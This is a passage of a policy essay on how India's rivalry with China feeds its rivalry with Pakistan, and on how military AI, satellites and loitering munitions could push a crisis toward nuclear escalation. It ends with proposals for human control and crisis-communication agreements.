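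How much of this pressure reaches Pakistan depends on whether the equipment gives India new capabilities there too. The long-range Agni-V missile adds little, because India's shorter-range missiles already cover Pakistan. A surveillance drone that India bought to watch Tibet can fly over Punjab the following week. Software is even easier to redirect. A program that India trained to recognise Chinese fighters, radars and air-defence launchers would also recognise many of Pakistan's, because Pakistan relies on Chinese weapons and uses the same models.

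Some AI does not transfer well from one opponent to another. India's May 2025 targeting system drew on records of the Pakistani army, which would be of little help against Chinese units in Tibet, so India would need to collect new data there. The argument that the India-China rivalry feeds the India-Pakistan one is therefore stronger for programs that recognise equipment than for programs that predict how a particular army behaves.

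### How Pakistan and China respond

Pakistan's response is easiest to see in its nuclear forces. Dalton and Zhao noted in 2020 that Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons, India's short-range systems and India's increasingly accurate conventional missiles could make both sides fear for their nuclear forces in a crisis. If India spent more on accurate missiles and sensors, Pakistan's fear would grow, even if India was spending because of China.

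There is less evidence that Pakistan is building AI in response to Indian AI, because Pakistan has revealed little about its software. It could also respond to Indian AI without using AI itself, by moving its launchers more often, building decoys or making more warheads.

China undoubtedly helps Pakistan, but its motives are disputed. Dalton and Zhao thought that a growing gap between India and Pakistan could push China to help Pakistan more, and warned that this might damage China's commitment to non-proliferation and its image. China has also invested in the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a group of roads, power plants and other projects that runs partly through territory India claims. It earns money from arms sales too, and its partnership with Pakistan is decades older than modern military AI. Gupta wrote that nobody can reliably tell whether China cares mainly about Pakistan's fears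 or uses them as a pretext. Nobody can therefore say how much of China's help is a reaction to what India has built.

### India's 52 surveillance satellites

India's planned surveillance constellation, the third phase of a military programme called Space-Based Surveillance (SBS-3), shows how its rivalry with China could feed the one with Pakistan. Akila News' *અવકાશમાં 'ત્રીજું નેત્ર' ખોલવાની તૈયારી* (2026), a report in Gujarati, says that India plans to put 52 satellites into low orbit by 2029 to watch its borders. In late November 2026, Subramani still described SBS-3 as a future system, so its effects so far are on other countries' plans.

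India sees the constellation as a way to catch up. It had already launched EOS-05, which IANS's *India’s EOS-05 satellite could reshape crisis dynamics in subcontinent* (2026) describes as a geostationary satellite, meaning it stays above the same point on the equator. EOS-05 can watch the region continuously, but it is about 70 times as far away as a satellite at 500 km, so it captures much less detail. Low satellites capture more detail, but India needs many of them to shorten the gaps between passes.

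With more satellites, India would leave a truck less time to move unseen. For a rough estimate, suppose each low satellite gets one useful image of a given place per day, and India spaces the images evenly. Five satellites would leave gaps of nearly five hours, in which a truck driving at 40 km an hour could travel about 190 km. Fifty-two would cut the gap to about 28 minutes and the distance to less than 20 km. Real gaps would be uneven. India would also have far more images than its analysts could study, so analysing them would be an obvious job for machine learning.

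Pakistan could see the same satellites as a way to find its mobile missile launchers, and Subramani gave it some reason to. IANS's *Long-range strikes, space power to drive India's future wars* (2026) reports that in the speech he named networks, space-based assets and long-range precision strike together as the backbone of India's future operations. Each is useful for conventional war, and he did not mention Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But a Pakistani planner has to consider what the three could do together, and India cannot easily prove that satellites used to track tanks won't also be used to track missile launchers.

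Pakistan has new satellites of its own, which China helped to launch. One of them, PRSC-EO3, has an inclined orbit that concentrates its passes over Pakistan, northern India and Kashmir, according to The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026). The Indian analyst Girish Linganna treats the programme as military and suspects that Pakistan and China share intelligence. The orbit suits spying on India, but it also suits taking frequent pictures of Pakistan's own farms. Chinese help with launches doesn't prove that the two countries share intelligence.

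Pakistan launched these satellites before SBS-3 was in service, and India now cites Pakistan's progress in space as a reason to speed up. So Pakistan is not simply reacting to satellites that India built because of China. Each country can point to something the other has launched or planned, and it's hard to tell which moved first.

SBS-3 probably gives China little reason to change its own nuclear forces. According to Dalton and Zhao, Chinese experts believed in 2020 that China was at least ten years ahead of India in strategic technology. China might hide its forces in Tibet more carefully, but a cheaper response would be to build more satellites for Pakistan or sell it more images. Either would confirm the assumption on which Subramani says India should base its plans.

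China might react more strongly if India got American help. Dalton and Zhao found that Chinese analysts worried less about Indian technology than about India moving closer to the United States through defence cooperation. Beijing might therefore be unconcerned by better Indian satellites but alarmed if India agreed to share satellite data with Washington.

### Crises start with militant attacks

The chain of rivalries does not explain well how crises between India and Pakistan begin. Militants attacked India's parliament in 2001, Mumbai in 2008, an army base at Uri in 2016, a police convoy at Pulwama in 2019 and tourists near Pahalgam in 2025. Each attack led to a crisis, and neither Chinese missiles nor American AI caused any of them. Starting with militant groups and Kashmir would do more to prevent the next crisis than starting with satellites.

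Supporters of the chain argument can reply that it concerns what happens after the attack. Chinese weapons affected the first night of the May 2025 conflict, and Indian leaders now have to consider them when choosing how to retaliate. This reply seems right to me, but it narrows the claim. China influences what India and Pakistan can do in a crisis and how dangerous each option looks, but the crisis usually has a local cause.

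Trouble on India's border with China does not always spread to its border with Pakistan. After Indian and Chinese troops clashed at Galwan in 2020, Pakistan did not open a second front that year, and in February 2021 the Indian and Pakistani armies recommitted themselves to a ceasefire in Kashmir. One explanation is that India wanted a quiet western border while it faced China in the north. If so, India's rivalry with China helped calm its rivalry with Pakistan.

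### China's place in the triangle

Chinese analysts mostly reject the idea of a nuclear triangle with India and Pakistan. According to Dalton and Zhao, few of them study the nuclear relationship with India. They think India built the bomb for deterrence and prestige, and see its claim that China forced it to as a political excuse. They worry much more about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which they see as a separate problem.

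Chinese experts say that China's military advantage over India makes war less likely, but that India's advantage over Pakistan makes nuclear war more likely. Gupta finds this position hypocritical and writes that, to Indians, it looks like a convenient explanation for arming Pakistan. The Chinese view may be partly defensible, since Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons first if it is losing a conventional war and India does not. But China is still part of the three-way rivalry, because India reacts to Chinese missiles and satellites whatever Chinese analysts think about India. China's lack of interest may make things worse by leaving Indian worries unanswered.

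Gupta herself was less worried than the chain argument would suggest. She expected no strategic arms race between India and China, because neither wants to match the other's arsenal, and thought that a more secure Indian ability to retaliate might make South Asia more stable. The claim about stability is plausible for submarines, which are hard to find and so reduce the pressure to fire early, but less convincing for surveillance satellites, which could help India find Pakistani launchers.

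Pakistani analysts argue that India uses China to justify weapons intended for Pakistan, and Chinese experts share some of this suspicion. India's long-range Agni missiles show that China is a real reason for it to buy more, though Subramani's wish to "overmatch Pakistan" shows that it is not the only one. For equipment that works equally well on both borders, India's intentions may not matter much to Pakistan, which has to plan for what the equipment can do.

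Some proposals for reducing AI risk nevertheless include only India and Pakistan, for practical reasons. The two countries already exchange lists of their nuclear sites every year and warn each other before they test ballistic missiles. India and China have no comparable nuclear agreements, and waiting for China to join could take a very long time. India and Pakistan could, for example, agree without China not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, because keeping that promise would not weaken India against China. A limit on surveillance satellites or on software for finding missile launchers would be much harder to agree on, because India would be giving up tools it wants for the Chinese border, and Pakistan might still get satellite images from China.

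## How these systems could turn a crisis nuclear

A crisis between India and Pakistan could turn nuclear even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer identified two uses of AI in conventional forces that could push a war towards nuclear escalation. One is decision-support software, which organises information for commanders, predicts events or recommends a response. The other is autonomy in sensors and weapons that could help with counterforce, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces. A government might escalate on purpose, cross an opponent's threshold without realising it, or escalate through a mistake or an unauthorised act.

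The framework covers all nuclear-armed states but not what happens when one supplies another. It suggests three dangers in South Asia: leaders have less time to check information, Pakistan fears for its missile launchers, and a conventional strike looks like an attack on nuclear forces. China's help to Pakistan adds a fourth danger, that India may respond to the wrong country.

### Less time to check

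Suppose Pakistani radars pick up a group of fast objects crossing the border. Software combines the tracks, labels them cruise missiles heading for an air base and recommends striking their launch sites. An officer with a minute or two to decide accepts the recommendation, although half the objects are decoy drones. Pakistan then hits more Indian bases than its leaders intended, India retaliates on the same scale, and the leaders on both sides learn about each step after it has happened.

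This sequence is easiest to stop at the officer's decision, but software could make it harder to stop there. SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Older automated systems cause it too, but machine learning can make it worse because the officer cannot follow how the program reached its output. Software can predict well where a ballistic missile will land, since that depends on physics, but it is much worse at predicting what an enemy government intends, which is what leaders most need to know in a crisis.

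India and Pakistan also have little time already. A ballistic missile would take about seven minutes to fly the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and Delhi. But a nuclear launch needs political approval, and Pakistan would first have to fit its stored warheads to missiles. These steps give people time to discover a mistake, unless a crisis has already led Pakistan to complete some of them.

The May 2025 conflict began slowly, with India striking 15 days after the Pahalgam attack. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told his commanders on 29 April to act "at your own time", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident*. Software that saves a few minutes hardly matters to a decision that slow, but it matters more once both sides are firing. India's military wants that speed. Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, a senior officer on the joint staff, said in June 2025 that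 future wars would go to whoever observes, decides and acts fastest.

South Asian Voices quotes Dixit and warns that one false alarm could set off retaliation "at machine speed". That would require a government to let software attack across the border without human approval, and there is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has done so. China has shortened the time to respond mainly by selling Pakistan fast, long-range missiles, which leave less time with or without AI. AI adds the risk that a tired officer trusts its advice too much.

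### Pakistan's fear for its launchers

If India gets its planned satellites, and software to search their images, Pakistani planners might decide they can no longer hide their truck-mounted missiles. In the next crisis, they might move the launchers out of their garrisons early and send warheads to them. India would see the trucks moving but could not easily tell whether Pakistan was hiding its missiles or preparing to fire them. If India considered attacking the launchers, or Pakistan expected it to, Pakistan would have a reason to use the weapons before losing them.

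India would find it very hard to destroy all the launchers, even with good software. Suppose its satellites photograph 10,000 large trucks, of which 50 are launchers. A program that recognises 95 percent of launchers and mislabels only 1 percent of the other trucks would flag 47 or 48 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks, so about two out of three alerts would be wrong. India would have to attack nearly 150 vehicles before they moved, and the two or three launchers the program missed would survive, along with Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft.

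SIPRI agrees that a successful counterforce strike would still take a great deal of force, but considers smaller and less varied arsenals, including those of India and Pakistan, more vulnerable to one than large arsenals. Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear scholar, argues more confidently in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review* (2024) that China, India and Pakistan can all retaliate after an attack, so none could disarm another. Her argument is stronger for China than for Pakistan, which has no nuclear missiles at sea.

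Pakistan could be afraid even if Sethi is right. Sahar Khan points out that AI can cause this fear just by changing what leaders believe about whether their forces would survive. She adds that leaders who think an enemy is watching their command posts may also feel pressure to act quickly.

AI is closer to essential here than in the other pathways, because only software could search the images before the trucks moved on. China contributes mostly indirectly, by influencing what India buys. Chinese images could calm Pakistan if they showed that Indian forces were not preparing to attack. But they could also help Pakistan find Indian launchers, which would give India the same fear.

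The sequence could stop if Pakistan moved its launchers but kept the warheads in storage, and India believed the warheads were still there. The two countries' agreement on missile tests does not cover launcher movements during a crisis.

### Conventional strikes that look nuclear

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sites, weapons or sensors. If India bombs a Pakistani air base to stop conventional raids, and the base also houses nuclear-capable aircraft, Pakistani commanders must work out whether India wanted to stop the raids or destroy part of the nuclear force. They may disperse or arm their remaining nuclear weapons as a precaution, which India may see as preparation for a nuclear attack.

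China has made this problem worse by jointly producing the JF-17 fighter with Pakistan. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) reports SIPRI's assessment that the JF-17 may take over the nuclear role from Pakistan's old Mirages. Because the JF-17 is also used for air combat, India would have good conventional reasons to attack its bases in a war, but Pakistan could reasonably worry that India was targeting its nuclear forces. SIPRI also believes that all of Pakistan's nuclear missiles can carry conventional warheads.

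China also mixes conventional and nuclear forces at some of its missile bases. Sethi thinks it does so partly on purpose, to make the United States afraid of hitting nuclear weapons by mistake. India would face the same uncertainty if it attacked one of those bases. This danger exists without AI, but targeting software could add to it if the software found a missile launcher but could not identify its type of warhead.

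### Kirana Hills

The best-known possible example of entanglement in the May 2025 conflict is at Kirana Hills, about 10 km from the city of Sargodha in Pakistani Punjab. *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (Saher Hiba Khan, 2026) describes past underground nuclear work at the site and its closeness to Mushaf air base. In the 1980s, Pakistani scientists used tunnels there to test bomb designs without a nuclear explosion. ThePrint's *Did India hit ‘nuke storage’ facility in Pakistan’s Kirana Hills?* reports that the hills are believed to contain a nuclear missile store. It is not publicly known whether Pakistan keeps warheads there now.

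India attacked the Sargodha air base during the conflict, and rumours soon spread that it had also hit the Kirana Hills. On 12 May 2025 a reporter asked Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, then the Indian air force's head of operations, whether this was true. Bharti joked that he had not known about any nuclear installations there, then said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

General Anil Chauhan, who had by then retired as chief of defence staff, gave a different account on 25 August 2026, reported most fully by Deccan Chronicle. He said that before the strikes on Sargodha, India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars in the area. Each could circle for about two hours, and one that found no target "comes down and hits somewhere". One "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, and he thought this could explain pictures in the Pakistani media of smoke rising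 from the area.

Chauhan's account sounds like an inference from the smoke rather than a report of an impact that India had tracked. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), he offered it as "maybe" an explanation. The headline is much more definite. In the quoted remarks, Chauhan said that the munition had hit a hill and that Pakistan's nuclear facilities were in the hills, but not that it had hit a facility.

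Chauhan also said that Bharti had "rightly clarified that we did not target Kirana Hills". But Bharti had said that India did not *hit* the hills, which is a stronger claim. Both officers may have been honest if Bharti did not know in May 2025 where every munition had come down. In that case, India could not have given Pakistan a reliable assurance at the time.

Pakistan rejected Chauhan's account. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Tahir Andrabi, said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised", according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). His statement would be true even if a small drone had exploded on an empty hillside. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian major general, went further than Chauhan. In Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), he says that something hit the hills "very,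 very accurately" and that the United States became active only afterwards. Such accuracy is hard to reconcile with a drone that came down because its flight time had run out. The timing of American diplomacy is also weak evidence for his account, because both sides were by then attacking air bases, which was reason enough for Washington to worry.

The type of weapon is also uncertain. The New Indian Express identifies it as a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, while NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) says only that it was "likely" one. Chauhan does not name a model in the quoted remarks. The model matters because a Harop can send video to an operator who chooses the target or calls off the attack, while the older Harpy needs no operator. Nobody has said publicly how much control an operator had over this munition, or whether anyone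 was still in contact with it when it came down.

Neither model needs machine learning to find a radar. In Chauhan's account, the munition found no target and came down somewhere its operators had not chosen. It did not mistake a nuclear site for a radar. Better recognition software might have helped it find a proper target, but it would be simpler to make such weapons come down in a safe area or disarm themselves when their time runs out.

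Public accounts do not name the maker of the radars near Sargodha, so it is also unclear whether they were Chinese. If they were, China's role in the incident was selling Pakistan the radars that the munition was targeting. Kirana Hills therefore illustrates how a conventional weapon could cause a nuclear scare, but it is weak evidence of danger from Chinese AI.

The scare could have been much worse if the munition had hit a tunnel entrance or a missile store. Pakistani commanders would have seen an explosion at a nuclear site while India was also attacking the nearby air base, and might have thought India was trying to destroy their warheads. Pakistan's ability to check the damage itself was probably the best chance of stopping the escalation.

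### Blaming the wrong country

Suppose a Pakistani missile destroys an Indian air-defence battery that moved only an hour earlier. Pakistan may have found the battery alone or with Chinese help. Indian commanders already assume in their planning that Chinese satellites will help Pakistan, so they may decide that China has joined the war. India might then jam a Chinese satellite or send more missiles to the northern border. If China had not helped, it would see this as an unprovoked attack, perhaps on a satellite its own nuclear forces use.

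India could also make the opposite mistake and punish Pakistan for a Chinese cyberattack. Khan describes a similar problem with drones, whose launch sites are often hard to identify. She warns that one wrongly attributed drone, combined with an automated response from air defences, could escalate a crisis further than anyone intended.

This pathway depends on China more than the others do, but it has the least evidence behind it. India later accused China of giving Pakistan live intelligence, but it is not known to have taken military action in response, and the war did not spread despite India's strong suspicion. India could also respond to the missile strike without establishing where the data came from, because it would usually know which country had fired.

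There is some evidence against close integration between China and Pakistan. South Asian Voices found no sign that the Pakistani air force's AI centre shares operational systems or real-time data links with China. Chauhan said in August 2026 that Pakistan's daily briefings had placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 300 nautical miles from its true position, and suggested that Pakistan had relied on foreign sources. He had an interest in making Pakistan look badly informed, but if he was right, the danger can come from inaccurate foreign data as well as accurate data.

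AI could worsen this confusion by helping someone forge a radar track or run a cyberattack faster than investigators can trace it, though the confusion could arise without AI.

### How close May 2025 came

In SIPRI's first judgement of the conflict, in June 2025, its nuclear researcher Matt Korda said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint's headline described a crisis that nearly happened, which is a stronger claim. Korda spoke 14 months before Chauhan's remarks, and his judgement does not depend on whether a drone hit Kirana Hills. It rests on India having struck bases with nuclear connections while false stories were spreading about what it had hit.

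India and Pakistan also showed a good deal of restraint in the May 2025 conflict. India limited its targets on the first night, and the fighting ended after four days. Both countries had held back in earlier crises too. Sethi writes that in 2019 Pakistan said its air force had considered bombing a military administrative complex but had dropped its bombs on open ground instead. Most contributors to *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia*, a book she edited (Sethi 2024), thought nuclear use in the region was unlikely. They wrote before the 2025 conflict, and the editors could not find a Chinese contributor.

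Chauhan's account of the last day is less reassuring. He said Pakistan telephoned at about 10 am on 10 May to ask for talks, and that he then approved a strike on Sargodha and asked the air chief for two more targets. One of India's principles was to always deliver the last strike. The fighting can still end if the other side accepts this, as Pakistan apparently did, but if both countries followed this principle, neither could stop first.

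Korda's judgement is compatible with the evidence of restraint. Leaders on both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but India still attacked a base about 10 km from a nuclear-linked site after Pakistan had asked to talk. The quick ceasefire shows that the leaders could stop when they wanted to, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if a stray munition had destroyed something important that morning.

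### Promises of human control

All three governments have expressed some support for human control, but they have avoided most of the international texts that would commit them to it.

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
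| Own position | Agreed with the US in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use | Said in 2026 that humans would decide on nuclear use | Wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons |

The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, but it is not legally binding. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the nuclear powers that voted against. Russia had called the discussion premature, while Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits of AI.

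India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nichole Ballawar, who used to work for India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because it wants rules that all states help to write, not because it disagrees with the aim. This is a personal interpretation, given in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026).

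Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command systems. This is a good objection, whatever Pakistan's motives, because in each of the pathways described here, poor information or fear could lead to a bad decision even with a human making the final choice.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits on this wider use of AI. Under its 2026 declaration, REAIM (2026), software that advises commanders should support human judgement rather than replace it, and states are invited to consider crisis-communication arrangements. Both ideas would help in South Asia, but they are voluntary, and the text does not mention nuclear weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*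 (2026) now lists 45, including Pakistan but neither India nor China.

### Agreements between India and Pakistan

Sahar Khan proposes smaller steps that India and Pakistan could take by themselves. Both could publicly repeat that humans will control nuclear launches. They could set up a channel for drone incidents, with agreed ways to establish who sent a drone and what it was doing. Their air-defence crews could follow a "pause-and-verify" rule requiring a second confirmation before an automated system attacks more targets during an unclear alert. Khan also suggests an informal understanding not to launch cyberattacks on equipment close to nuclear command systems.

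The pause rule looks like the most useful of these measures for preventing hurried mistakes, and each country could adopt it without trusting the other. But a real attack might get through during the pause, so commanders would resist applying the rule to the weapons that need the fastest response.

Kirana Hills is almost exactly the kind of incident the drone channel is for. India could have told Pakistan that it had sent radar-hunting munitions to Sargodha, that some might come down in the wrong place and that it was not attacking nuclear sites. But this message would also have warned Pakistan about the munitions, and Pakistan might not have believed the rest. India took 15 months to offer even a tentative public explanation. The channel would work better if the two sides agreed in peacetime on a short message that an officer could send when a weapon went astray, without admitting fault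 or revealing a target.

South Asian Voices suggests upgrading the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs to a secure, round-the-clock link that connects to air force operations rooms. After suspected jamming or spoofing, each side would share its raw radio records within 12 hours. A 12-hour deadline is far too slow to stop a missile exchange, but sharing the records could prevent a false accusation from causing the next round of strikes.

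China would complicate this even if it stayed out of the fighting. Pakistan might need Beijing's permission to share radio records from a Chinese radar or missile, because the records could reveal Chinese secrets. Pakistan can promise limits on the use of its own satellites but not of China's. If India asked where targeting data had come from, it could not tell from a Pakistani denial what China had done.

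India would need to ask China directly. The two countries have arrangements for handling border incidents but no nuclear dialogue. Sethi explains that China refuses to discuss nuclear weapons with India because India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states, including China. A channel for satellite and cyber incidents might avoid that obstacle, since China could use it without recognising India as a nuclear power. India could then ask China about an incident before jamming a Chinese satellite, although China could still lie and would have little reason to disclose what it gives Pakistan.
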